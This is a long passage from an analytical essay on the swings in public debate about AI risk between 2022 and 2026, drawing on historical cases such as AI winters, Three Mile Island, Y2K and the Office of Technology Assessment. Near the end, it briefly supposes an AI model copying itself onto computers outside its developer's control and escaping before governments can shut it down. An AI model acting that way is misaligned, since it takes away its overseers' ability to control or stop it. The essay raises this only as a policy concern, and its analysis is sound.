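4. **Gradual decline.** Some people become discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored. A newer issue attracts their attention.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the offices and programmes that governments set up in the meantime usually survive.

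The years from 2022 to 2025 follow this sequence fairly closely. ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, the Bletchley summit combined alarm with confidence that governments could cooperate, and by 2025 politicians were complaining about the cost of rules. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of Downs's theory on the American government and found that organisational activity peaked during or just after the peak in public concern. Britain and the United States both announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, within months of the extinction statement.

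Downs's theory predicts that attention will fade while the problem remains, but attention to AI did not fade for long. The share of Wall Street Journal articles mentioning AI and risk was still rising in 2025, and alarm returned in 2026. This revival doesn't refute Downs, who allowed for "spasmodic recurrences of interest". But because his theory permits both fading and revival, it is hard to test on timing alone.

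Downs expected a problem to go through the cycle of public attention if it hurts a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, if it comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it is not exciting, or no longer is. Britain's hand-loom weavers met all three conditions, and so did American factory workers who lost their jobs in the 1960s. AI clearly meets only the second, because many people benefit from it. Most Americans expect it to reduce the number of jobs, so the harm may not be limited to a minority, and new models and incidents keep the subject exciting. On Downs's reasoning, public attention to AI is therefore unlikely to decline in the usual way.

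Downs also underrated the effect of real conditions. He thought that public perception of most crises depended more on the cycle than on changes in the problem itself. But worry about automation faded in the mid-1960s as unemployment fell by almost half, which explains the loss of interest at least as well as boredom does. Even where the cycle fits, it mainly describes how much attention a problem gets. It cannot explain why commentators who were still following AI closely in August 2025 went from fearing it to doubting it.

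### How a belief can spread

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) offers an explanation for the rise in attention. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The more people talk about a danger, the more likely it seems, so still more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade.

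In an informational cascade, people who know little adopt what others appear to believe. Suppose ten officials publicly judge in turn whether a new model is dangerous, and each has one equally reliable piece of private evidence. The first two have worrying evidence and call the model dangerous. The third has reassuring evidence, but two opinions outweigh one, so the third official also calls it dangerous. The same reasoning applies to everyone after that. All ten may call the model dangerous even though eight had evidence suggesting it was safe.

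In a reputational cascade, people say what they think will win approval, whatever they believe. "Availability entrepreneurs" try to start cascades by publicizing particular cases, as environmental groups did with Three Mile Island and business groups did with unusually large damages awards. Kuran and Sunstein think such campaigns often do good by bringing attention to neglected problems, but can also spread serious mistakes.

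The claim that 95 per cent of companies got no return from AI spread much like an informational cascade, with newspapers and investors repeating it even though its source was unclear. The sell-off after Citrini's fictional account of 2028 may be another example, since the essay presented a scenario and no new data about jobs.

The theory predicts that people with a lot of private information will be the hardest to sway and that everyone else will follow the crowd. For AI as a whole, the pattern is nearly the reverse. Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, revised his forecasts in both directions, while public concern barely moved after the summer of 2023. *Social media and moral panics* (2020) argues that social media intensifies people's tendency to panic, which makes three years of steady polls even more surprising. A cascade may have contributed to the rise in concern after ChatGPT's release,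 but it can't easily explain why concern then held steady.

The investor Marc Andreessen called fear of AI a moral panic in 2023. He later pointed out in *Availability Cascades* that the size of a cascade doesn't show whether its subject is important. This weakens his earlier argument, because a panic can be about a real danger.

### Promises raise money and then disappoint

Researchers and companies need money before they have results, so they describe what their work might achieve. *Broken Promises* (2018), an essay on American AI from 1956 to 1996, examines how such promises contributed to repeated booms and busts. Ambitious promises attract more money, but funders can later compare them with the results.

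In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI projects. Its head asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to survey the field. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), Lighthill saw value in automating particular tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much more critical of attempts to connect the two, especially by building general-purpose robots, and thought AI had failed to deliver what its supporters had promised. One reason was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program can choose among ten actions at each step, it faces 100 possible sequences after two steps and a million after six.

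John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disputed James Lighthill's verdict on AI research. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. But the Science Research Council wanted help deciding which funding requests to support, and British funding for AI shrank after Lighthill's report.

Popular histories call the following years the first "AI winter". The historian Thomas Haigh rejects this in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He reports that membership of the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did lose funding. According to TWiT, which interviewed Haigh, he thinks the idea of a general decline came mainly from insiders at such places. Membership doesn't measure funding, but its growth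 is hard to reconcile with a worldwide collapse.

The bust of the late 1980s was much broader. It centred on expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules collected from specialists to tasks such as diagnosing an illness or checking a customer's order. Governments in Japan, the United States and Britain funded large research programmes. Phillips studied the companies that grew up around this work in *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999). They included Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which sold expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used.

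In 1984 two leading researchers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, warned that business enthusiasm for AI was out of control. They predicted that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, that funders would then make deep cuts, and that serious research would end. The industry began to collapse three years later. Ordinary computers had become good enough to replace the specialised ones, and companies found that large sets of rules were hard to keep up to date. In *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh describes a government-funded bubble followed by a two-decade slump. An analyst who worked with the industry recalls in *AI memories* that the expert-systems business never became very large but attracted undue attention.

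Nuclear power's troubles in the 1970s began in a similar way, with low fixed prices that led utilities to underestimate the cost of later reactors.

If this explanation is right, disappointment should lead funders to withdraw, which should then slow research. In 2025 the disappointment came, but funders did not withdraw and research did not slow. Demand for computing power soon exceeded supply, and models kept improving. In *Implications for AI Research*, Ted Senator compares the current boom with the expert-systems one and notes that past busts hurt research as well as commercial investment. A similar bust could still happen.

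Broken promises also don't explain alarm well. The New York Times wrote less about AI after 1987, but its coverage stayed mostly hopeful, which suggests that people lost interest in AI without becoming afraid of it.

### Interested parties push both ways

Critics of AI alarm often call it a "technopanic". *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) describes a cycle in which campaigners raise the alarm about a new tool, journalists and politicians amplify it, the public gets used to the tool, and the alarm fades. In the 1920s, for example, newspapers blamed jazz for suicide and murder. Grady and Castro argue that alarm attracts funding for campaigners, and they advise governments to hold off on new rules for generative AI. Their employer, the Center for Data Innovation, belongs to a think tank that takes donations from technology companies.

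*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) lists signs of a panic, including religious language, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and silence about the costs of those controls. The paper concedes that AI can pose real threats and that many critics argue sensibly. These signs are useful for judging how someone argues, but not whether the danger is real, because people can describe both real and false dangers in either sensational or technical language.

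The panic cycle predicts that fear will fade with familiarity, but overall concern about AI in the United States has so far stayed level as chatbot use has grown. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) found that people who grew up with a technology are less likely to think it corrupts the young. Concern about AI has grown most among adults under 30, but even the youngest of them were about 14 when ChatGPT appeared, so this is not yet a fair test of that finding.

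*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) suggests that some worries about AI will pass, as earlier worries about portable cameras and drones did. But a fear can fade because people dealt with its cause. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about "instantaneous photographs" in the article that proposed a legal right to privacy. American courts and legislatures later adopted versions of that right.

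In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis lists predicted catastrophes that never came, such as mass famine and peak oil. He includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because COVID-19 killed 7 million. But that figure counts only the deaths countries officially reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so this forecast was much less foolish than the others on his list.

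Lewis also thinks that companies use fear to attract attention. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* develops this idea, arguing that alarm can be a form of advertising. A founder who says a product might end civilisation is also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful. The article's examples are Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, though it accepts that both might have believed their own warnings.

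Nobody can observe sincerity directly, but several checks can help to separate a sincere warning from a sales pitch.

| What to check | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Did the warning cost the speaker anything? | Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to speak freely. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos | Sincerity, though Anthropic also gained publicity |
| Did the view come before the incentive? | Altman called superhuman AI a threat in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI | Unclear, because he may already have been planning the company |
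| Does the speaker accept rules that would bind them? | Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. OpenAI opposed California's safety bill in 2024 | Some self-interest, though the two proposals differed |
| Does the speaker tell everyone the same thing? | Gates said that executives worried in private but kept quiet while raising money | If true, evidence against alarm as advertising |
| Can outsiders check the claim? | Independent tests supported Anthropic on writing exploits more than on finding flaws | The claim was partly right, whatever the motive |

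Only the last check bears directly on whether a warning is true. The same checks apply to people who reassure the public. Andreessen, for example, would probably lose money if governments slowed AI down.

News outlets also have an interest, since frightening stories attract readers. But Piper and Pearman found that North American outlets' AI articles were less gloomy than their other articles, which suggests that they were not exaggerating the dangers of AI in particular. Their AI coverage was most negative when it concerned politics, media, entertainment and law, and more positive about health care, finance and computer chips. Journalists may be gloomiest about AI in their own industry, but the study did not test why coverage varied by topic. Companies influence the good news too. In a study of the British press cited by New Lines Magazine, more than half of AI articles were about new industry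 products and 12 per cent mentioned Musk.

Interests can intensify each swing in the debate, but they cannot explain why it began when it did, because they hardly change. Investors wanted profits and newspapers wanted readers in 2023, 2025 and 2026 alike.

### The speakers change more than their minds do

The mood of a debate can turn when editors, ministers and conference organisers choose to listen to different people. If this is the main cause of the swings, we would expect most people to keep their views while the attention shifts to different people. This is roughly what happened in the 1960s, when the best-known participants in the automation debate hardly changed their views. It happened again in early 2025, when a new administration brought different advisers into the White House.

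Morris attributes optimistic predictions of rapid progress largely to company founders and investors, and predictions of doom to writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner on AI risk. But some people have expressed both hope and alarm. Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 and later published essays about the wonderful future AI could bring. A journalist can therefore get a hopeful quotation or an alarming one from the same person, and the tone of the news can change even when the speakers and their beliefs stay the same.

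This explanation is weaker for 2026, when Gates, Derek Thompson and Dwarkesh Patel all publicly revised important views. The study of early ChatGPT tweets supports it only indirectly, and none of the other opinion or news studies follows the same group of commentators through the whole period. Until one does, how much of the swings comes from new speakers and how much from changed minds will remain partly a matter of judgement.

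### Does Orben's cycle fit AI?

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, helps to explain why each technology brings in new speakers. Orben, a psychologist, named the cycle after the figure in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill forever. It has four stages:

1. People become worried about a new technology, usually because of its effects on children.
2. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists to find the answer.
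3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they lack a theory that would let them reuse research on earlier technologies.
4. The evidence comes too late to guide policy. A newer technology then takes over as the object of concern, and the process begins again.

Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Researchers later asked similar questions about comics, television, video games and social media. They typically began by asking whether the technology harmed children in general, and only later examined differences between children, content and uses. According to Orben, worry about each technology usually subsided because a newer one arrived, before researchers had settled the question.

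Orben and J. Nathan Matias have since extended the argument to AI. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, technology companies leave much of the safety research to outside scientists, who lack money and data. These scientists cannot produce strong evidence quickly, so governments struggle to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. Companies can also cite the lack of evidence as a reason to delay new rules.

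The cycle fits worries about children and AI companions very well. Parents and politicians are again asking about addiction and loneliness, millions of people already use the products, and long-term studies will take years. Governments also turned to scientists after the Bletchley summit, setting up testing institutes and commissioning Bengio's report.

Orben's account fits the wider alarm about AI less well. In the cases it covers, worried adults mostly thought that other people, particularly the young, were in danger. Many of the people alarmed about AI are afraid for themselves, such as writers and programmers who might lose work. Others helped to build the technology, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement comparing it with nuclear war. Their involvement doesn't prove them right, since they may overrate the importance of their own work or want publicity, but unfamiliarity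 with AI cannot be the cause of their fear.

AI research doesn't start over completely when models outgrow old tests. METR, for example, can still compare models from 2023 and 2026. No newer technology has displaced AI, either. Each new model is still called "AI", so it tends to renew the old worry instead of replacing it.

### Which explanations fit best

This section ranks the explanations below by how well each accounts for changes in the debate's direction, which are harder to explain than its volume.

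| Rank | Explanation | Where it fits best | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence arrives in lumps | The timing of Three Mile Island and of three of the four turns in the AI debate | Early 2025, and the gloomy reaction to GPT-5 |
| 2 | The speakers change | The mid-1960s and early 2025 | The people who changed their minds in 2026 |
| 3 | Promises disappoint | Expert systems, reactor orders and August 2025 | The alarm of 2023 and 2026 |
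| 4 | Attention has its own cycle | The fading interest in displaced workers | The return of alarm in 2026 |
| 5 | Interested parties push | The volume of both hype and warnings | The timing of any turn |

The top two explanations, lumpy evidence and changing speakers, complement each other. A release or an accident gives editors and ministers a reason to call different people, who then influence how the public interprets the event. Broken promises also help explain August 2025, when commentators were comparing GPT-5 with what OpenAI had led them to expect. Lumpy evidence ranks first because its timing is the easiest to check, but its lead is small, and a study that followed the same commentators from 2022 to 2026 could reverse the order.

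Some observations fit none of the five. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose among Americans under 30 and fell among those aged 50 to 64, although both groups saw the same releases, promises and headlines. Fear of losing entry-level jobs might explain the rise among the young, but not the fall among the older group.

It is also unclear why public concern rose sharply in 2023 and then leveled off. Pew's June 2026 survey came after the fall in software shares and the Mythos announcement, yet it found concern only two points higher than a year earlier. People may have formed their opinion of AI in the first few months and seen little reason to revise it, but none of the explanations predicts that.

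Piper and Pearman did not establish why North American news is more negative in general than news from other regions, or why its coverage of AI was still slightly more cautious after they adjusted for that.

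## What the swings do to preparedness

Swings in the debate can help or hinder a society's preparedness. Alarm led the United States to adopt nuclear emergency plans and Britain to set up a team that could test AI models. Before 1979, confidence in reactors led officials to neglect emergency planning. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Ready beforehand | What alarm produced | How long it took | What lasted |
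|---|---|---|---|---|
| British machinery, from 1811 | Parish poor relief, and old labour rules that Parliament was repealing | The death penalty for frame-breaking; later, factory inspectors | 12 months; 22 years | The inspectorate, until 1975 |
| American automation, from 1961 | Advice from the 1955 hearings | A retraining law and a commission | 10 months from Kennedy's speech to the law | Retraining, until 1973 |
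| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Draft emergency zones and some resident inspectors | Emergency plans, INPO and better training | 9 to 17 months | Nearly all of it |
| ChatGPT to Bletchley, 2022–23 | A European draft law, but no G7 team that could evaluate frontier models | Safety institutes, company frameworks and US reporting duties | 10 to 11 months | The institutes and frameworks, but not the US duties |
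| Summits to bubble talk, 2024–25 | The institutes and frameworks | Alarm was fading, but California and New York still passed safety laws | 12 months from California's veto to its new law | California's law is in force; New York's starts in January 2027 |
| Return of alarm, 2026 | Britain could test Mythos; Washington had no plan for withdrawing a model | A voluntary US testing order and stricter rules at OpenAI | 8 weeks from Mythos to the order | Too early to judge |
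| Job-loss forecasts, 2013–26 | Unemployment insurance and small training grants | Bills in Congress and $500 million of private money | No federal programme 18 months after Amodei's warning | Too early to judge |

Governments and companies usually responded to a shock within about a year, but the quickest responses were not the most useful. Parliament took a year to make frame-breaking punishable by death and 22 years to create the factory inspectors.

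Sudden harms led to more lasting action than slow ones. The Three Mile Island accident changed how every American nuclear plant operates, while hand-loom weavers, laid-off factory workers and graduates who can't find office jobs got inquiries, temporary programmes or bills that haven't passed. The swings can't fully explain this neglect of slow harms, because British opinion of machinery stayed divided for decades without swinging much, and Parliament still did little for the weavers.

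### Rules that take effect in a different mood

A law can take so long to write that the mood that produced it has passed by the time it applies. The table shows the number of months from the first formal proposal to when the rules began, or will begin, to apply.

| Instrument | Proposed | In force | Months | Mood at the start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | Little public interest; talk of a bubble |
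| EU AI Act, main high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 (originally 63) | Little public interest; unknown |
| California's frontier AI rules | February 2024 (SB 1047) | January 2026 (SB 53) | 23 | Alarm fading; alarm about to return |
| US reporting rule | September 2024 | Never | Stopped after 4 | Alarm fading; a race for AI |

The figure of 51 months overstates the delay for general-purpose models, because the European Commission's first draft left them out. In June 2023, about 26 months before the rules applied, the European Parliament voted for a version that covered them. California's figure of 23 months covers two bills, and the second took only 12 months.

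The American rule was the only one of the three to fail completely, because it was still a draft when Trump took office. The EU needed eight months and a new law to postpone part of its AI Act, and most of the act survived. A change of mood is therefore most dangerous to a rule before it becomes binding. Once legislators have adopted a rule, a long wait before it takes effect gives opponents time to weaken it, but they have to win another vote.

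### Warnings that depend on fast progress

*Bubble Politics*, by the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht, describes another way a swing could do harm. Writing after GPT-5's release, Leicht expected AI to keep improving but thought AI shares might soon fall anyway, because investors were betting on futures that could not all happen. Some expected a few countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, to run AI services for the whole world, while others expected every country to build its own data centres. One group would lose money even if AI succeeded, and its losses could frighten other investors into selling.

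Leicht worried mainly about what officials would conclude from a crash. Most experts who advise governments on frontier AI earned their reputations by predicting faster progress than others expected. Officials keep old memos and meeting notes, and could treat a crash as proof that these experts had been wrong, even though share prices don't measure what AI can do. Leicht thought this would weaken support for both safety rules and government help to the AI industry, since advocates of both say AI will soon be very powerful. Populist politicians could then dismiss expert advice altogether.

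The events of 2026 tested little of this argument. The February sell-off came from fear that AI was becoming too capable, the opposite of the crash he had in mind. The disappointment with GPT-5 was a closer test. Leicht reported that policymakers were already asking whether the model had flopped, and Sacks used the disappointment to declare the "doomers" wrong. Yet Newsom signed SB 53 less than eight weeks after GPT-5's release, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December. Both bills were well advanced when GPT-5 came out, so a new proposal might have fared worse.

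Leicht was right that politicians could win support by attacking AI, but they did not need a crash to do so. In 2026, candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses and electricity bills while the industry was still growing.

He advised experts caught out by a crash to say little until interest revived, because public corrections would remind people of their old claims. This might protect their reputations, but it would leave officials with uncorrected forecasts. Kokotajlo, by contrast, published revisions that moved his dates both earlier and later. Experts can also reduce the risk by basing proposals on what models have already done. For example, a rule for models that can break into well-defended computers makes sense whether or not AI companies are profitable.

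### How governments lose expertise

Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, after nearly a decade of complaints that Congress depended on the executive branch for technical advice. One representative said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Over more than two decades, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents on subjects from health care to national security.

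The new Republican majority in Congress closed the office in 1995. The office had a budget of $22 million and fewer than 200 staff, according to a news report from that year in the online archive *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1995) reported that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. Closing the office would provide about a ninth of that cut.

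Critics complained that the office's reports were slow, costly and sometimes biased, and that other agencies could do the same work. The office was little known outside Washington, so few voters would have noticed its closure. Fading interest in technology was not the main reason it closed.

Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so the office still exists on paper but has no staff or money. From 2002 Congress asked its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, to take on some of the work. The auditors produced 16 technology assessments by 2019, less than one a year. That year they set up a dedicated team of 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. The two records are not directly comparable because the older office's total includes minor papers, but Congress clearly spent decades rebuilding what it had closed to save $22 million a year.

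The federal government lost AI expertise much faster in 2025. In *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, Bennett interviewed Angelica Quirarte, a former official who had helped recruit about 250 AI experts in less than a year. She estimated that about 10 per cent of them remained by April 2025. This is one person's estimate, but other evidence also points to large losses. According to Lawfare, the administration planned to dismiss 497 recently hired or promoted employees at NIST, the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute.

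Defense One's *After pushing thousands of federal tech workers to leave last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 technology workers left the federal government between Trump's inauguration and the end of 2025. The net loss was 17,228, so agencies hired only about one person for every eight or nine who left. The government laid off about 450 of them, though many of the others said they left because of threats of dismissal or a hostile workplace. By February 2026 the government was trying to recruit 1,000 early-career technologists.

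The administration was still interested in AI when these experts left. In April 2025, during the departures, the White House told agencies to recruit people with experience of building AI systems. Campaigns to shrink the government caused most of the damage in both 1995 and 2025. The lapse of Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2022, when unemployment was low, is a better example of a programme that lost support partly because its problem seemed less urgent.

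### The year 2000 problem

Successful preparation can also make later preparation harder, because the original warning looks false when the harm doesn't occur. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K.

Many early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. In 1999 a pension program could work out the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 99. In 2000 it would subtract 35 from 0 and get minus 35. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, says that nearly all programmers knew about the fault, but most organisations postponed repairs until the late 1990s. By then people also feared that the chips built into lifts, pipelines and power stations would fail.

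Estimates put spending on the Y2K problem at $500 billion worldwide and $100 billion in the United States, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, found hundreds of faults but no serious disruption. The faults included delayed Medicare payments, double billing by some credit card companies, trouble with a spy satellite system and an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange. The report judged that the spending had been necessary.

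In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, yet the country had no more trouble than those that had prepared for years. Small businesses and schools that did nothing were also mostly fine. Quiggin thought the evidence was available in advance. Consultants had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would come during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000, which implied about twice as many the following year. No critical system failed in 1999, so by that ratio none would fail in 2000 either. He recommended fixing most systems only after they failed.

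Whether waiting makes sense depends on what a failure would cost. Suppose a repair costs $200,000 and removes a 1 per cent chance of failure. If the failure would cost $5 million, the expected loss is $50,000, so waiting is cheaper. If it would shut down a power station and cost $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million, so the repair is worth the money. Quiggin accepted that some critical systems needed repairs in advance. But managers had a reason to repair everything, since they could expect blame for a failure and almost none for wasting money.

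Umpleby explains Italy's success differently. International companies had been working with Italian utilities and important businesses for some time to repair equipment, but apparently nobody had told the government. When the national coordinator asked the utilities, they replied, "It's been fixed." Countries that started late could also learn from those that had started early. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software companies distributed corrections worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves.

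Quiggin replied that if Italy could rely on other countries' work, Australia could have done the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. That would have been cheaper for Australia, but if every country had waited, nobody would have written the corrections. Umpleby's account of Italy comes largely from a conference of people who had run the repairs and had reason to think well of them. The account is plausible for large utilities but explains less about small organisations with their own equipment.

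The Senate committee's figures support a middle position, that repairs to important software were probably worthwhile but much of the checking of ordinary devices was not. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of built-in chips to fail, or 2,000 to 3,000 in every 100,000. Tests in late 1999 put the rate at 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. But nobody could be sure the rate was that low until engineers had tested the chips.

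According to Quiggin, no government seriously compared the costs and benefits afterwards. A $10 million study would have cost one ten-thousandth of what the United States spent. Officials could have left a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counted the failures. AI developers could similarly test a model in a sealed environment with and without a safeguard, and publish both results. Otherwise people may mistake a year without incidents for proof that the safeguard was unnecessary.

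The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, the day it published its final report. It had identified hacking as the next major challenge and warned that 15 agencies and nine congressional committees shared responsibility for protecting vital infrastructure. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the date change, Quiggin found that almost nobody on either side had changed their mind.

### Delays that steady opinion would not remove

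Government would lag somewhat behind AI even if public opinion never swung. The EU postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months, but even if a change of mood caused all of that delay, the other 63 months, or four-fifths of the wait, would remain.

American agencies also hire and budget slowly, whatever the public mood. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) attributes the slow hiring to long procedures, security clearances and lower pay than private companies offer. Just under 3 per cent of the 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available. At the pace METR measured from 2023, the length of the tasks leading models can complete would grow about eighteenfold in that time.

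Even so, agencies kept adopting AI as the debate changed direction. In 2025, 41 of them reported more than 3,600 uses, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, though clearer reporting rules explain some of the increase. Their safeguards did not keep up, and more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks.

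Companies have been slow to adopt AI too. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025. Slow adoption gives governments some time to prepare for job losses, but much less time to prepare for the danger from a model like Mythos, because a single developer can create it.

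Incentives also affect preparedness, and calmer debate would not change the ones AI developers face. Umpleby says that Y2K repairs usually cost a company less than 1 per cent of its operating revenue and protected its own business from a fault with a known date. An AI developer that delays a model to test it may lose customers immediately, while many of the benefits of testing go to other people.

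Doezema and Frahm dispute the idea that governments lag behind AI. In The New Atlantis, they argue that governments chose to promote AI and to rely on voluntary principles to control it. They compare AI to a horse that governments bred and then pretended had bolted. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes. Ten months later Congress approved $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute. When the EU appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI, at least 26 had ties to large technology companies.

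The objection is persuasive about priorities, since a government that can pay for AI research can also pay for people to test the results. If officials chose not to fund testing, faster lawmaking alone won't solve the problem. But private companies paid for most frontier models, and even officials who funded AI research in 2017 could not have known what those models would be able to do.

### When should governments prepare?

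One answer is to prepare before the evidence is in. Régis and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on limited information or wait for proof that may come too late. Some kinds of preparation take years. Britain could test Mythos in April 2026 because it had begun hiring specialists in 2023, when nobody knew which model would need testing. By contrast, officials had to find a supplier of potassium iodide during the Three Mile Island accident.

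Early preparation can target the wrong danger, as Britain's influenza plans did before COVID-19. It can also go too far, as when some organisations checked before 2000 whether their microwave ovens would work after the date change. The case for acting early is strongest for measures that are cheap and useful in many possible futures, such as employing people who can test a model, and weaker for expensive measures that depend on one forecast.

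Others would rather adapt as effects appear. Vickers and Ziebarth cite Amara's law, that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. They recommend experiments, for example with a basic income, before any radical change. Régis and colleagues want governments to become more resilient by reducing weaknesses, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to change course. A hospital whose staff can work from paper records is better protected against an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary hacker or a power cut, without having to predict which will come first.

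Britain's Government Office for Science took a step in this direction in July, when it published several possible futures so that officials could check whether their policies would work in each (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*).

Adapting works best when harm appears gradually and people can repair it. It is a poor plan for a model that has copied itself onto computers its developer does not control. Resilience costs money before anything goes wrong, so it needs political support in calm periods too. Governments may also see a harm clearly and still do little, as Parliament did while weavers' pay fell for a generation.

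A third group expects states to do little until a crisis forces them to act, which is why Wilkinson and colleagues want draft treaties ready beforehand. In their paper for Chatham House, a research institute, they imagine AI failures freezing financial markets, or autonomous weapons crossing a "red line" and provoking a deadly response.

Under this plan, governments could start drafting without first agreeing on how enforcement would work, who would pay or how much sovereignty they would give up. Existing organisations could act sooner. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

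Three Mile Island supports this approach, because officials had drafted the emergency zones beforehand, but they had also settled how large the zones would be. A draft treaty that postpones the hardest questions would leave ministers to answer them during a crisis. The plan also depends on the size of the crisis. The Hugging Face break-in led mainly to new company rules and a lawsuit, while an incident large enough to produce a treaty might do irreversible damage. If people lose work gradually, there may never be a crisis that draws attention to them.

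Supporters of these approaches often worry about different harms. Governments can watch hiring figures and expand help for workers as the evidence improves, but they can't wait for an AI system to escape before deciding who has the power to shut it down. The approaches compete mainly for money and officials' time.

### Commitments that outlast a mood

A permanent public body can keep working after attention fades, but creating it by law is not enough. Laws created both the factory inspectorate and the Office of Technology Assessment, but the inspectors enforced rules that mill owners had to obey, while the office gave advice that Congress could do without. American nuclear operators kept paying for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) out of self-interest.

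Britain's AI Security Institute has less protection, because companies do not need its approval to release a model. Parliament could require developers to have their models tested before release, or charge them a fee to pay for the institute. Either change would make the institute harder to close without anyone noticing. However, compulsory tests would delay some useful products, and a regulator that relies on an industry's money may become too friendly with it.

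Income support can expand without a new vote if the law already defines who qualifies. Vickers and Ziebarth consider American disability insurance one of the most important responses to the long decline in factory jobs. Congress created it for other reasons, but it grew automatically as more people qualified. However, it pays only people who can show a lasting disability, so it does not help healthy workers who lose their jobs.

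Senator Wyden's proposal would automatically provide up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefits once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so if unemployment started at 4.5 per cent, another 6.8 million people would have to become unemployed before the full 52 weeks were available. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would add less than one percentage point to the unemployment rate, even if AI had caused the whole gap and everyone affected counted as unemployed. A trigger based on hiring among young workers would respond sooner, but it would also respond to ordinary recessions.

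AI developers' safety frameworks already commit them to act if a test shows that a model has become dangerous, but the companies can rewrite these commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A nuclear operator can't change the rules this way, because it needs an acceptable emergency plan to keep its licence.

The tests also have to remain accurate as models improve. METR's plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required extra safeguards at 24 hours, nobody could have been confident whether the model had reached that threshold. Legislators could require the safeguards whenever a test is inconclusive. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better tests, though they might have to restrict some harmless models in the meantime.
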